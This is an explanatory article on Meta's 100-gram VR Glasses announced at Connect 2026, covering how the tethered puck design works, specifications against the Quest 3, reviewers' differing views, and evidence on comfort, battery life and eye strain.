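# Meta VR Glasses: the 100-gram virtual reality device announced at Connect 2026

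## What Meta announced and how the device works

Meta VR Glasses are a virtual reality device from Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. They look like an oversized pair of spectacles and weigh about 100 grams. A cable connects them to a pocket unit, which Meta calls the puck, that holds the processor, battery and storage. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, presented the device on 23 September 2026 at Connect, the company's annual event in Menlo Park, California. The device costs $1,299.99 in the United States with 128GB of storage, and Meta plans to start shipping it in spring 2027.

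The glasses are not yet on sale. Horaczek (2026), in *Meta's new $1,300 VR Glasses*, reported the day after the keynote that preorders had not opened. On 5 November, Lance Ulanoff also gave the price as $1,300 in TechRadar's *Meta's VR glasses gave me something Vision Pro and Galaxy XR haven't* and expected the glasses between April and early June. According to ケータイ Watch's *本体約100gのVR端末「Meta VR Glasses」発表 27年春発売* (2026), Meta had not set a price for Japan by 24 September; the dollar price comes to about 206,000 yen.

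Until the device ships, the only evidence about it is Meta's specifications and the demonstrations Meta arranged for journalists. Meta (2026) describes the product as glasses "you can comfortably wear for hours", but Ulanoff's demonstration lasted 45 minutes, which is too short to confirm this.

Meta showed the device instead of a new model of Quest, its all-in-one VR headset. Bell (2026) called it "more portable but less immersive" in *Meta VR Glasses hands-on*. According to Herrera (2026), in *Meta announces new lightweight virtual reality glasses to one-up Apple's Vision Pro*, Zuckerberg explained on stage that Meta would "build fewer VR devices and only release them when we have real breakthroughs", and that it had heard many people were less interested in wearing a headset.

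Meta VR Glasses hold an opaque display in front of each eye, so a wearer looking straight ahead sees only what the displays show. The name is a little misleading because Meta also sells glasses that people wear in the street and see through. These include Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which are ordinary spectacles with a camera and speakers, and a more expensive model with a small display in the right lens.

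### Why a headset carries a computer

A VR headset shows each eye the same scene from a slightly different position, so that the scene appears to have depth. It also changes both pictures as the head moves, so that a virtual room seems to stay still while the wearer looks around it. To do this, the system has to measure the head's position and redraw the scene from the new viewpoint many times a second, which takes a lot of computing.

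Early consumer headsets such as the Oculus Rift of 2016 left that work to a desktop PC connected by a cable. The Quest line moved the computer into the headset, so the wearer needs no PC and can walk about freely. As Horaczek explains, the strap must then carry the processor, its power supply and its cooling as well as the displays. The processor gives off heat a few centimetres from the skin, so it needs a heat sink and a fan. The processor and fan need a battery, which adds enough weight that the headset needs a substantial strap. The Quest 3, the usual comparison for the new device, weighs 515 grams.

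Other companies have already moved some of this weight off the head. Apple's Vision Pro and Samsung's Galaxy XR keep the battery in a pocket but the computer in the headset, as the VR news site UploadVR noted before the launch. The Bigscreen Beyond 2, a headset for PC gamers, weighs 107 grams and contains displays and optics but no processor, battery or cameras. It needs a powerful PC and at least one wall-mounted tracking station. Meta's glasses weigh about the same but include cameras, and their computer fits in a pocket.

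Meta had tried a split design before. In 2024 it showed Orion, a prototype of augmented reality glasses, which have transparent lenses and lay images over the real world. Orion did its most demanding computing in a wireless puck but kept the tracking chips in the glasses, UploadVR reported at the time. A wireless design adds weight because the glasses need their own radio and battery. With a cable, Meta could remove the battery and every processor from the VR glasses.

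Before the announcement, UploadVR had followed the device through the codenames Puffin and Phoenix. An early report described a headset with a tethered puck and no controllers, operated by eye and hand, which Meta hoped to release in 2027. By then, Meta had reportedly cancelled La Jolla, a more direct competitor to the Vision Pro, because of the cost of its micro-OLED displays and other components. The VR Glasses nevertheless use micro-OLED displays.

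### From camera to eye

*Meta VR Glasses Officially Announced, Shipping Spring 2027 For $1300* (Heaney, 2026) gives the fullest technical account of the split between the glasses and the puck. Heaney writes that the glasses have no onboard computing, "not even a tracking coprocessor". They therefore have to send every measurement to the puck and receive every picture from it.

Outward-facing cameras in the glasses film the room. Software can work out how the head has moved from the way fixed objects shift in the video. It can also pick out the wearer's bare hands, so that gestures replace controllers (hand tracking). Four more cameras film the eyes. The device also tracks facial expressions, which Meta uses for video calls.

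All of this data runs to the puck through a cable Meta calls the optical tether. An optical fibre carries data as pulses of light, and a very thin one can carry far more than a copper wire of the same size. The tether also powers the glasses, so it presumably contains metal conductors, since glass fibre does not conduct electricity.

In the puck, a Qualcomm chip called the Snapdragon Reality Elite tracks the user's head, hands and gaze, then draws the scene twice, once for each eye. Eye-tracked foveated rendering reduces the computation needed. Human vision resolves fine detail only in a small patch at the centre of the gaze, so the chip draws that patch in full and the rest more coarsely. The sharp patch has to follow the eye, so the technique depends on the eye cameras, which the Quest 3 lacks.

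The finished pictures go back up the tether to the two displays, which can show a new image 120 times a second. The amount of data involved may explain why Meta chose fibre. Each display has 2,412 by 2,288 pixels, so the pair has about 11 million. Sending 120 images a second at 24 bits per pixel takes about 32 gigabits a second without compression, and the tether also carries camera video the other way. Meta may well compress the pictures, and Heaney gives no figure for the cable's actual data rate.

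Speed matters as much as the volume of data. If the picture arrives late, the virtual world lags behind the wearer's head movements, which looks wrong and can make people feel sick. The cable's length adds very little delay, since light crosses a metre of fibre in about five billionths of a second. The significant delay comes from reading the cameras, computing the scene and refreshing the displays. Heaney reports no measurement of this delay, so reviewers will need a retail unit to test how well the system handles quick head turns.

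The displays and lenses are at the end of the path. Micro-OLED displays are very small and dense, and their pixels emit their own light, so a black pixel is off. The LCD panels in the Quest 3 have a backlight, which partly leaks through dark areas. Heaney notes that every headset Meta has released since the original Oculus Quest has used LCD.

The eye cannot focus on a screen a few centimetres away without a lens in between. A simple lens has to sit some distance from the screen, which makes older headsets stick out from the face. A pancake lens reflects light back and forth inside itself, fitting the same optical path into a thinner space, so the display can sit close to the eye. The Quest 3 also uses pancake lenses. Meta says it designed special pancake lenses to suit the VR Glasses' small frame, according to Gizchina's *Meta VR Glasses Weigh 100g and Get IMAX Enhanced Certification* (2026).

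### How the glasses get down to 100 grams

Meta says the glasses are five times lighter than a Quest 3, which is accurate, since they weigh 100 grams and the Quest 3 weighs 515. Part of the saving comes directly from taking out the battery and processor, and the rest comes from having much less heat to remove.

The displays and cameras still produce heat, though presumably far less than a processor drawing a 3D scene, and Meta cools them through the frame, without a fan. The frame is made of a magnesium alloy, which Takahashi (2026) says in *Meta VR Glasses are coming in spring 2027 with 5K viewing* is rigid and strong and helps keep everything cool. Magnesium is about a third less dense than aluminium and conducts heat much better than plastic, so a few grams of it can hold the parts in place, spread their heat and release it into the air. Meta had already used magnesium frames on its 2024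 prototype, according to the company's *Orion*.

A metal frame this small probably could not cool a Quest's processor without a fan, so the passive cooling depends on the processor being outside the frame. The smaller lenses and displays also save weight, but they narrow the field of view.

Most of the system's weight is now in the puck, which sits in the wearer's pocket. Gizchina puts the puck at around 300 grams and remarks that "the complete system is not a 100-gram computer". Together, the glasses and puck weigh about 400 grams without the cable, roughly a fifth less than a Quest 3. The reduction on the face is much larger. That may be the right thing to optimise for comfort, since 300 grams is less noticeable in a jacket than on the nose.

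Descriptions of the puck's size vary. *Meta VR Glasses Announced* (Duro, 2026) compares it to two stacked smartphones. According to a summary in TWiT.tv's *Meta Unveils New VR Glasses* (2026), Scott Stein of the technology site CNET described it as about the size and thickness of one phone. Stein had tried the device in person, so his description is probably more accurate. The puck clips to a pocket or bag, and Meta rates its battery at up to three hours of video.

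### Seeing the room

The opaque displays block the wearer's view of the room. The usual solution is passthrough, in which the outward cameras film the surroundings and the displays show the video live and in colour. Adding virtual objects to this video, such as a cinema screen on the wearer's real wall, is called mixed reality.

The alternative is to let real light in through transparent optics, as Orion did. Heaney compares Meta's device with the Xreal Aura, glasses that also run from a puck with the Snapdragon Reality Elite, and counts full opacity among the advantages of Meta's approach. An opaque display can completely hide the wall behind a virtual screen, whereas a bright room tends to show through the picture on transparent lenses. With Meta's device, though, the wearer sees the room ahead only as sharply as the cameras can film it, and would stop seeing it if the puck lost power.

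Most VR headsets also have a padded surround that presses against the face and blocks light. Meta VR Glasses have no surround, so their sides and bottom are open, a design known as an open periphery. The wearer can see the real room directly at the edges of vision and glance down at a cup or a keyboard. In passthrough, the wearer sees a video image of the room in the middle and the actual room around it. Only someone wearing the glasses can judge how well the two match at the border.

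The visible room is a distraction during a dark film or an immersive game, so Meta offers optional light blockers that cover the open periphery. Duro reports that they snap on. Heaney expects the glasses to be at their best without them. With the room blocked out, the wearer sees a picture much narrower than a Quest's, surrounded by darkness.

### Specifications and software

The table compares Meta's figures for the glasses with those for the Quest 3. Most come from Heaney's comparison, published on the day of the keynote. The headset weights come from Horaczek, and the puck's weight and the microSD limit come from Gizchina. Field of view is the angle the picture covers, with the horizontal figure listed first and the vertical second. Pixels per degree (PPD) is the number of pixels within one degree of that angle, so a higher number means a sharper picture.

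| | Meta VR Glasses | Quest 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the head | about 100 g | 515 g |
| Weight of the puck | about 300 g | no puck |
| Displays | micro-OLED, 2412 × 2288 pixels per eye | LCD, 2064 × 2208 pixels per eye |
| Field of view | 70° × 66° | about 110° × 96° |
| Sharpness | 37 PPD | 25 PPD |
| Passthrough | colour, 26 PPD | colour, 18 PPD |
| Chipset | Snapdragon Reality Elite | Snapdragon XR2 Gen 2 |
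| Memory | 12GB | 8GB |
| Storage | 128GB, plus microSD up to 1TB | 512GB, no card slot |
| Tracking | hands, eyes and face | hands |
| Controllers | optional, not in the standard box | in the box |

Meta advertises the screen as a "5K Infinite Display". The "5K" seems to refer to the combined width of the two panels, which is 4,824 pixels. Each eye sees only one panel, and neither panel has 5,000 pixels in any direction.

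The puck runs Horizon OS, the same operating system as the Quest 3, and supports all the same apps and games, so it avoids the lack of software that new kinds of devices usually face. Heaney expects these apps and games to appear at a notably higher resolution because of foveated rendering and a faster chip, the Snapdragon Reality Elite, which he describes as essentially the next generation of the Quest 3's processor under a new name.

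The new device has a quarter of the Quest 3's built-in storage. Its microSD slot, the first on any Meta VR hardware according to TWiT.tv, makes up for some of the difference. Duro expects the card to store games as well as films.

The lack of included controllers matters more for anyone who plans to play existing Quest games, many of which need buttons and sticks. Quest 3 and Quest 3S owners can pair the controllers they already have. Everyone else can buy Meta's Touch Plus controllers separately or look for the bundle that Meta says it will offer through some retailers.

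## Three views of the device

People who write about VR rarely dispute Meta's specifications, but they disagree about what kind of product the glasses are. Meta and many journalists who tried the glasses believe a lighter device will win over people who never took to headsets. Many committed VR players believe Meta has given up too much of what makes VR worth having. Other writers see the device mainly as a private screen that fits in a bag, and compare it with display glasses as much as with the Quest.

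### Weight as the obstacle

The argument for the glasses is that people seldom use the headsets they own, and a lighter one might get more use. In *I Think Meta's $1,299 VR Glasses Just Solved The Form Factor*, written for the technology site BGR, Jewiss (2026) describes owning both a Vision Pro and a Quest 3 and often taking them off early "because my head has had enough". Jewiss considers weight the biggest factor in whether a headset gets used at all. If that is right, a sharper display or a faster chip does little for a headset that people rarely wear, and taking 400 grams off the head could do more for VR, even if the picture is somewhat worse.

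James Pero of the technology site Gizmodo takes the argument furthest. In *VR Headsets Are So Cooked* (2026), he asks where headsets fit in once a pair of glasses can do the same things. He found that the glasses mostly do them better than a Quest. He doubts that the puck, a phone-sized unit on a cable, is any more of a burden than a computer resting on the nose and forehead. He calls the narrow field of view "easily the biggest downside".

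Other journalists who tried the device were about as positive. Hamish Hector wrote in TechRadar's *I’ve worn Meta’s VR Glasses* that it could be the best VR headset he has used. His colleague Lance Ulanoff, who tried the glasses six weeks later, called them "eminently comfortable" in TechRadar. Gallagher (2026) wrote in *I tried the Meta VR glasses* that the device makes the Quest 3 "look like a child's toy" and is the headset Apple should have made. The headline of Android Central's *Meta made a VR headset that's 83% lighter and 60% smaller* also compares the device with the Vision Pro.

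Scott Younker's account may be the most useful, because Meta needs to persuade people who do not already like VR. In Tom's Guide's *I just wore Meta's new VR glasses*, Younker says he is not an advocate of headsets, which he finds bulky, isolating and not very useful. The demonstration won him over, and his headline describes clunky headsets as "officially dead". However, a less bulky design addresses only the first of his complaints. The open periphery may make the glasses less isolating, but being lighter does not necessarily make them more useful.

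The weak point in Meta's argument is that many people finding headsets heavy doesn't show that weight stopped everyone else from buying one. They may have seen no use for VR, disliked being cut off from the room, or found the price too high. Past products don't settle the question. The Vision Pro was heavy, but it also cost $3,500 at launch, so either could explain its troubles. The Bigscreen Beyond 2 is just as light as Meta's device, but it needs a gaming PC, which rules out most of the people Meta wants to reach. Meta's device will be a better test than either, although at $1,300 it will also leave the effect of price unclear.

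Pero points out that Meta pulled back from VR during 2026 and closed game studios, which made observers doubt the future of VR as a whole. At Connect, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told the audience that "VR gaming is alive and well". Pero thinks Meta has an incentive to convince people of this, and that the glasses make the promise feel real.

### The players' objection

Three days after the keynote, Younker collected readers' responses in Tom's Guide's *Looks like two steps back for VR to me*. The title is one reader's verdict, but most of the responses either debated whether the glasses count as VR or came from people who seemed excited to try them. Some people who follow the subject therefore doubt that the device belongs in the category, though the comments are not a measure of how common this objection is, since they come from readers who felt strongly enough to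 write.

Skarredghost, a VR developer and consultant who attended the launch and writes the blog The Ghost Howls, gives a fuller account of the objection in *My take on Meta VR Glasses* (2026). He sorts most of the critics in his social media feed into two groups, devotees of the Vision Pro and hardcore VR enthusiasts. The enthusiasts distrust Meta and say the narrow field of view ruins immersion and feels like looking through binoculars. They also expect small glasses to sit less steadily than a strapped headset during active games, although Meta plans a special strap for fitness. Some of them want the industry to go back and build an "Oculus Rift 2", a successor to the 2016 PC headset.

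This objection is stronger than the tone of some of the posts suggests. Immersion separates VR from a television, and it depends heavily on a virtual world filling the wearer's view. Heaney calls the field of view "a major compromise". Williams's *Meta VR Glasses FOV Simulator* multiplies width by height to put the visible area at 44% of the Quest 3's. That is a rough measure, and the page wrongly describes the glasses' optics as waveguides, transparent plates that guide light to the eye. But the simulator is a sensible idea, because it masks the picture in a Quest 3 so that owners can judge the narrower view for themselves.

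Players would also pay more for this smaller picture. Heaney lists the Quest 3 at $600 with controllers included, less than half the price of the glasses. The Steam Frame, a headset from the games company Valve, costs $1,059 and has a field of view of 110° by 110°. Someone who mainly wants to play VR games at home gains little from the glasses' portability.

Skarredghost answers that every headset is a compromise, and that the loudest critics of a device are usually people it was not designed for. A company has to decide who a product is for and what to sacrifice, and each sacrifice makes the product less interesting to some people. Apple put graphical quality first in the Vision Pro. Enthusiasts with expensive gaming PCs want the greatest possible immersion and will pay for it, so they were never likely to want a device that sacrifices immersion to be lighter.

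This explains the quarrel well, but it does not answer the complaint. Meta showed the glasses in place of a new Quest, and players who are told the device is not for them may reply that this is why they object. Meta also markets the glasses to players. It promises the whole Quest catalogue and has announced new games for hand tracking, including a mode of the rhythm game Beat Saber called Flux. Quest owners can therefore fairly judge the glasses as a successor to their current headset.

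Skarredghost is less convincing on the Vision Pro's defenders. He guesses that most of them are reacting emotionally and would praise the same glasses if Apple had made them. Even if that is true, they could still be right about the field of view. They also argue that comparing the glasses with a three-year-old product is unfair. Skarredghost partly agrees. He thinks both devices are made for media and productivity but differ greatly in specifications, timing and target users.

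### A private screen to carry

Heaney reports that Meta plans to market the device as "a cinema, a courtside seat, and a workspace in one device", a description that leaves out games. Writing for the games site Kotaku, Haddick (2026) concludes in *Meta Promises Lightweight VR Multimedia Headset, Launching in Spring 2027* that Meta is positioning the glasses as "primarily a multimedia device", with games as one of several uses. Bell's description of the device as "more portable but less immersive" fits this reading. Bell tried it for Engadget and preferred its hand and eye tracking to a controller.

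Heaney writes that the device is, at its core, "the same product proposition" as the transparent Xreal Aura, though with a larger field of view, higher resolution and eye tracking. Pero also saw a resemblance to the Aura in his first report from the demonstration, and thought "mixed reality" was a more accurate label than VR.

The players' complaints matter much less if the glasses are treated as a screen. A narrow view cuts off part of a game world, which is supposed to surround the player, but viewers can shrink a film to fit. Watching basketball doesn't require a controller. The open periphery is distracting in a game but useful at a desk or on a train. According to TWiT.tv's summary of Scott Stein's impressions, which the site labels as AI-generated and human-reviewed, the glasses can also act as a monitor for a laptop or phone connected over USB-C.

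But as a screen, the device competes with display glasses, which show the picture from a phone or laptop and start at around $300, according to the same summary. Meta therefore has to show that tracking, a better picture and the Quest's software are worth about $1,000 more to someone who mostly wants to watch films on a plane. Many buyers will also already have a television and a laptop.

Pero, one of the device's warmest reviewers, came away wanting the glasses, but in his first report he had reservations about two of the three uses in Meta's slogan. He did not expect to make any pair of glasses his main way of watching things, though he would choose these if he did. He also could not see himself choosing to work with virtual monitors, except perhaps on a plane.

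Haddick doubts that a lighter device with some immersive entertainment and games will persuade people who have ignored VR for years, because Apple struggled to reach beyond existing enthusiasts with its own device. Meta would reply that few people have had the chance to use this kind of device in comfort. Sales in 2027 to people who have never owned a headset would be good evidence of which view is right.

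### What the demonstrations can show

The people who have worn the glasses are mostly enthusiastic, and much of the criticism comes from people who have not. This may be because the device is better than its specifications suggest, because Meta arranged the sessions and would naturally show the device at its best, or both.

Pero describes his session in the most detail. It lasted 20 minutes in a fairly dim room and began with eye-tracking calibration, in which he looked at a series of dots and pinched his fingers at each one. He then tried six activities, for an average of little more than three minutes each. He watched part of a Billie Eilish concert and a clip of the New York Knicks, played Beat Saber, and drove in the racing game Forza, which streamed to the glasses from a remote server. He also looked between three virtual monitors and typed on a keyboard that the device projected onto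 a flat surface.

Hector had 30 minutes with the device before the official announcement. Ulanoff's longer session, in November, lasted 45 minutes, only about half the length of a short feature film.

A few minutes are enough to tell whether a picture looks sharp or a menu responds to a pinch. Several journalists reported similar impressions of the display and the low weight, so these are unlikely to be one person's quirk. Faults found in such short trials are more informative than successes, since Meta had every reason to avoid them. Pero found the projected keyboard slightly laggy, although he had liked the same feature on a Quest. Stein thought the gesture and gaze tracking could still be more accurate. Meta has until spring to fix both, so they are better treated as things to check in the finished product than as settled defects.

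Comfort over a whole evening is much harder to judge. Pero did not notice the fatigue he would expect from a headset, but the kind of discomfort Jewiss describes builds up with use. Pero said he would need more time to know how annoying the puck is, and he wanted to try the glasses in full sun. An open design looks better in a dim room because little stray light reaches the eyes.

Pero's comparison with the Vision Pro was more tentative than it appears in his second article. In his first report he judged the two screens to be of similar quality, but added that he had not used Apple's device extensively. Two days later he wrote that the display "is on par with the Vision Pro" and left out the qualification.

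The critics' evidence also has limits. Skarredghost relies on conversations with people who tried the glasses and on his own test of a similar device in China, a Gravity XR reference design (a sample product that shows other manufacturers what they could build). Players who object to the field of view are mostly going by the number, but Pero's hands-on experience supports them. He called the difference from a Quest "very noticeable", though he would not quite call it tunnel vision.

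### The questions that divide them

Wearing time matters most to Meta's side. If people still take the glasses off after an hour because of pressure on the nose, heat or the cable, Meta has narrowed the picture for little gain. The players' objection will matter to fewer buyers if people forget they are wearing the glasses.

The picture and the controls matter most to players. They need to know how much a game made for a 110-degree field of view loses at 70 degrees, and how many games work well with bare hands. Both matter less to someone buying the glasses as a portable cinema, who will care more about which films and live sport they can show and whether text is comfortable to read for a full working day.

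Meta's Muse assistant could strengthen the case for using the glasses as a workspace if it saves people effort in ordinary tasks. Whether the glasses are worth $1,300 also depends on what the buyer would otherwise use. That price looks modest next to a Vision Pro, which Pero says currently costs $3,700, but it is harder to justify next to a $600 Quest 3 or a $300 pair of display glasses.

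## Can it be worn for hours?

Meta says people can comfortably wear the glasses for hours, and Takahashi relays the company's examples of watching a full film and working through a long flight. No journalist's trial lasted longer than 45 minutes, so anyone judging the claim before spring has to rely mostly on the weight, the fit, the battery rating and research on people who wore other headsets for long periods.

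### What the weight figures count

At about 100 grams, the glasses are 81% lighter than the 515-gram Quest 3. The comparison with Apple's Vision Pro depends on the model. Nicholas Sutrich, who tried the glasses for Android Central's *I have no idea how Meta made a VR headset*, calls them 83% lighter, which assumes a 600-gram Vision Pro, the lowest weight Apple gave for the original 2024 model. Jewiss puts the Vision Pro at 26 to 28 ounces, or roughly 740 to 790 grams, which fits the heavier model Apple sells now. The glasses are about 87% lighter than that model.

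These percentages count only the weight on the head. The puck's weight is less certain. Heaney's detailed list of specifications doesn't include it, and the figure of around 300 grams comes from Gizchina and from Duro, who names no source. That figure is plausible for something the size of a phone or two, but it is best treated as an estimate until Meta publishes a number. The table uses it alongside Apple's and Samsung's own figures for their headsets and battery packs.

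| Device | On the head | In the pocket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta VR Glasses | about 100 g | about 300 g (estimate) | about 400 g |
| Quest 3 | 515 g | nothing | 515 g |
| Galaxy XR | 545 g | 302 g | 847 g |
| Vision Pro (2024) | 600–650 g | 353 g | 953–1,003 g |
| Vision Pro (current) | 750–800 g | 353 g | 1,103–1,153 g |

Meta's system is still the lightest as a whole. The first column matters most for comfort on the head, and the last for packing.

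The 100-gram figure is also approximate. Heaney quotes Meta as saying "around" 100 grams, and Android Central reports that the glasses come in two sizes, which probably differ by a few grams. Prescription inserts, light blockers and the length of cable hanging from the frame would all add a little. These differences are small compared with the weight of a 515-gram headset, but ten extra grams are easier to notice on the bridge of the nose.

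### Why distance from the face matters

The head balances on a joint at the top of the spine, roughly level with the ears. Anything worn in front of the face tips the head forward, and the muscles at the back of the neck have to pull against it. This tipping effect, or torque, is the weight multiplied by its horizontal distance from the joint. A thick headset therefore loads the neck more, both because it is heavy and because its weight sits further forward.

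Suppose all 515 grams of a Quest 3 sat 12 centimetres in front of the joint, and all 100 grams of the glasses sat 10 centimetres in front. The headset would produce a torque of about 0.6 newton-metres and the glasses about 0.1. The real Quest figure is lower because part of its weight is in the strap. The head weighs about 4.5 kilograms, and if its centre of mass is 2 centimetres ahead of the joint, it produces about 0.9 newton-metres when upright. On these assumptions, the headset adds about two-thirds to the torque the neck muscles normally balance, while the glasses add about a tenth.

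In *Evaluation of physical workload affected by mass and center of mass of head-mounted display*, Chihara and Seo (2018) had 12 people wear test headsets of 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6 kilograms, with the centre of mass towards the front, in the middle or towards the back. They estimated neck load from muscle activity and body angles while people looked ahead, up and down, and bent forward. More mass increased the load in every posture, but the best position for the mass depended on the posture. Even the lightest headset was eight times as heavy as Meta's glasses, so the study is better evidence that weight adds to neck load than of how much load 100 grams would add.

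With glasses this light, posture probably matters more than the device. Tilting the head 30 degrees to look at a keyboard moves the head's centre of mass forward and can roughly double the torque it exerts on the neck, which adds several times as much load as the glasses do. Someone who works for three hours with virtual monitors placed too low could get a stiff neck because of their posture, not the weight of the glasses.

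### The nose and ears

According to Android Central, Meta's glasses have adjustable nose pads and arms that fold like ordinary glasses, instead of a Quest's foam surround and strap. This avoids the strap marks and flattened hair that put some people off headsets, but it rests their weight on a few small areas of skin.

A lighter device can therefore press harder in one spot. If the nose pads carried 80 of the 100 grams over two square centimetres of skin, each square centimetre would support 40 grams. A 515-gram headset resting on 40 square centimetres of foam would average about 13 grams per square centimetre, before counting the pull of the strap. These contact areas are guesses, and a good nose pad can spread the load better, but the example shows why a fivefold cut in weight need not reduce soreness by as much.

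Ordinary spectacles weigh perhaps 20 to 40 grams, and Ray-Ban Meta glasses about 50. People wear both all day, but many still find that spectacles leave dents in the nose or slide down when they sweat. The Meta VR Glasses weigh at least twice as much, with most of the weight at the front. Tighter arms would stop them slipping but press harder on the temples and behind the ears. Problems like these tend to appear in the second hour of wear. The two sizes and adjustable pads should help, though people whose faces fall between sizes may still have trouble.

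Reports on fit are favourable so far. TWiT.tv's summary of Scott Stein's impressions says the glasses sit lightly on the face and feel more wearable than most competitors. In TechRadar's *Meta's VR glasses strike a balance*, Ulanoff wished he did not have to take them off. Pero complains that headsets are heavy, mark the forehead and get warm, and says the glasses greatly reduce these problems but do not eliminate them. His demonstration lasted only 20 minutes, so it could not show how much of each problem remains after a few hours.

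Android Central also says that Meta does not intend people to wear the glasses all day, as they might wear its camera glasses. The promise of "for hours" is therefore smaller than it may sound, and a film or an afternoon's work would fulfil it.

### Prescription lenses and eye spacing

People who wear glasses often struggle with headsets, because their frames have to fit inside. Meta's device sits too close to the face to wear glasses underneath comfortably, so it takes prescription inserts. Android Central reports that these attach magnetically to the device's lenses, so a household can share one device and swap the inserts. Meta's range may not cover strong prescriptions, and the inserts add to the cost.

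The wearer also has to slide the lenses by hand to match the distance between their pupils, which averages about 63 millimetres in adults and varies by a centimetre or more in either direction. If the lenses are too close together or too far apart, the wearer looks through them off-centre, which can blur the picture and tire the eyes. A borrower who changes the inserts but forgets to move the lenses could get a headache and mistake it for an effect of VR itself.

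### Three hours of battery

Meta rates the puck for up to three hours of continuous high-resolution video. That is enough for almost any film, though the 3D film *Avatar: The Way of Water* lasts three hours and 12 minutes. An eight-hour working day or a flight from London to New York would need nearly three full charges, and a five-and-a-half-hour flight across the United States almost two.

The rating is also a best case. Video playback is fairly light work for the processor, so a demanding game will probably drain the battery faster. Lithium-ion batteries also lose capacity with age, and a puck at 80% of its original capacity would last about two hours and 24 minutes, which is too short for some blockbusters. Meta rates the Quest 3 at a little over two hours of mixed use, and Apple rates the current Vision Pro at three hours of video. Three hours is therefore normal for this kind of device,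 but it may feel shorter with the lighter glasses, because face pain used to make people stop sooner.

Jewiss reports that the puck charges at 45 watts, but neither he nor Heaney says whether the glasses work during charging, which matters a great deal for long sessions. A 45-watt charger should supply more than enough power to run the puck. Good lithium-ion cells store up to about 300 watt-hours per kilogram, so even if all 300 grams of the puck were battery, it would hold 90 watt-hours. Using that up in three hours would take 30 watts. The puck's real consumption must be well below that, because it also has to fit a computer and a case.

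Heat could be a bigger problem, because charging the battery and running the processor both warm the same small box. To keep the temperature down, Meta could limit charging speed or performance, or tell users to take the puck out of their pocket. Quest headsets work while plugged in, so Meta will probably allow that here too.

If so, an office worker could leave the puck plugged in on the desk, and the three-hour limit would hardly matter. For an airline passenger, a modern USB-C socket at the seat or a power bank may be enough, but the older USB ports on many aircraft supply only about 10 watts, which might slow the battery drain without stopping it. If the puck has only one USB-C port, a laptop that uses the glasses as a monitor would have to supply both power and video.

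### Living with the puck and cable

Pero noticed that the puck had "a little heft" but thought it was probably inoffensive. At 300 grams, it is heavier than most phones and would pull noticeably on light clothing. People without pockets or a belt will have to put it somewhere else.

The puck also moves the processor's heat from the face to the pocket. This is generally better, because facial skin is sensitive and warm air can fog lenses. But a pocket traps heat, and even a phone can become unpleasant to hold when running a demanding game. Reviewers should measure the puck's temperature after an hour of gaming, both with the puck in a pocket and with it on a table.

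Heaney calls the cable light and flexible. It still runs from the frame past the neck to the waist, where an armrest or a seat belt can catch it. A headset strap would absorb a small tug, but glasses held on by nose pads and ears could shift enough to move the lenses out of line with the eyes. The risk is low during a film, when the wearer moves little, and higher for someone who gets up repeatedly during a working day or swings their arms in a game.

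### A week of work in VR

*Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (Biener, Kalamkar, Nouri and colleagues, 2022) is the best-known test of long wear. Sixteen people did their normal work for five eight-hour days in VR and for another five at an ordinary desk. In VR, they wore a Quest 2, which weighs 503 grams. The team kept the VR setup simple to make the two weeks comparable, rather than trying to create an ideal virtual office.

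VR was worse than the desk on most measures. In VR, participants reported 35% more task load, 42% more frustration and 48% more eye strain, and they rated their productivity 16% lower. Two more people dropped out on the first day with migraine, nausea or anxiety. Those who stayed seemed to get over some of their early discomfort during the week.

For *Hold Tight* (2024), Biener and colleagues went back through 559 hours of video from the experiment and counted how often people adjusted the headset or supported it with their hands. These movements are a more direct sign of physical discomfort than questionnaire answers. Over the five days, adjustments fell by 46% and hand support by 42%. People took it off less often as the week went on, but for longer each time.

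This study is useful history, but it does not predict how people will fare with Meta's glasses. At 100 grams, they should hardly need holding up. Their sharper picture should also make text easier to read than on a Quest 2, and a wearer can see a drink or a keyboard below the frame. Everyone in the study wore the same headset, so it is unclear how much of the frustration came from weight and how much from blurry text or awkward software. Repeating the experiment with the new glasses and a heavier headset with the same picture would help separate these causes.

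### Eye strain that lighter glasses do not remove

When people look at a nearby object, their eyes turn inwards so that both point at it (convergence), and the lens in each eye changes shape to bring it into focus (accommodation). The brain links the two, so turning the eyes inwards also prompts them to focus closer.

A conventional VR display breaks this link. Its lenses fix the picture at one optical distance, often between one and two metres, and the eyes must focus there to see it sharply. But the software can place virtual objects at any apparent distance by shifting the left and right images. Researchers call the resulting mismatch the vergence-accommodation conflict.

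If a display has a focal distance of two metres and the wearer's pupils are 63 millimetres apart, a virtual cinema screen two metres away makes the eyes converge by about 1.8 degrees, which matches their focus. For a virtual page half a metre away, they must converge by 7.2 degrees while still focusing at two metres. In dioptres (one divided by the distance in metres), the eyes are focusing at 0.5, whereas a real page at that distance would require 2. A gap of 1.5 dioptres is large enough to tire many people.

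Hoffman, Girshick, Akeley and colleagues (2008) tested this directly in *Vergence–accommodation conflicts hinder visual performance and cause visual fatigue*. They built a display that could show images at several focal distances, so they could compare matching and conflicting cues on the same equipment. When the cues matched, viewers merged the two images faster, judged fine depth better and reported less fatigue. This is strong evidence that the conflict causes some eye strain, whatever the headset weighs.

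Meta's glasses use flat displays behind lenses, and nothing in the published specifications suggests that they can change focal distance, so they should have the same conflict as a Quest. Watching a film on a large, distant virtual screen is easier on the eyes than reading a document at arm's length or following small objects near the hands. Developers can help by making text larger and placing it further away.

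The open sides complicate desk work. A wearer can look under the frame at a real keyboard and focus on it normally, but must refocus at the display's fixed distance when looking back up. Even the same desk can require a different focus when seen directly than when seen through the cameras. This may be harmless, since people already refocus when they look from a keyboard to a monitor, but a 45-minute demonstration is a poor test of that.

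## How much the wearer sees, and how sharply

A display has a fixed number of pixels, and the lens in front of it sets how wide an angle they cover. A narrower angle makes the picture sharper, but the picture fills less of the wearer's view. Meta chose a narrower angle for the glasses, 70° by 66°, compared with roughly 110° by 96° on the Quest 3.

The Vision Pro's two displays have 23 million pixels, about twice as many as Meta's pair, but Android Central puts it at around 34 pixels per degree (PPD) and Meta's glasses at 37. The Vision Pro has fewer pixels per degree because it spreads them over a wider view.

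Most of Meta's gain in sharpness over the Quest 3 also comes from a narrower field of view. Dividing panel width in pixels by horizontal field of view gives an average of about 19 pixels per degree for the Quest 3 and 34 for the glasses, an improvement of 84%. The new panels are only 17% wider in pixels and would average 22 pixels per degree if stretched over the Quest 3's 110°.

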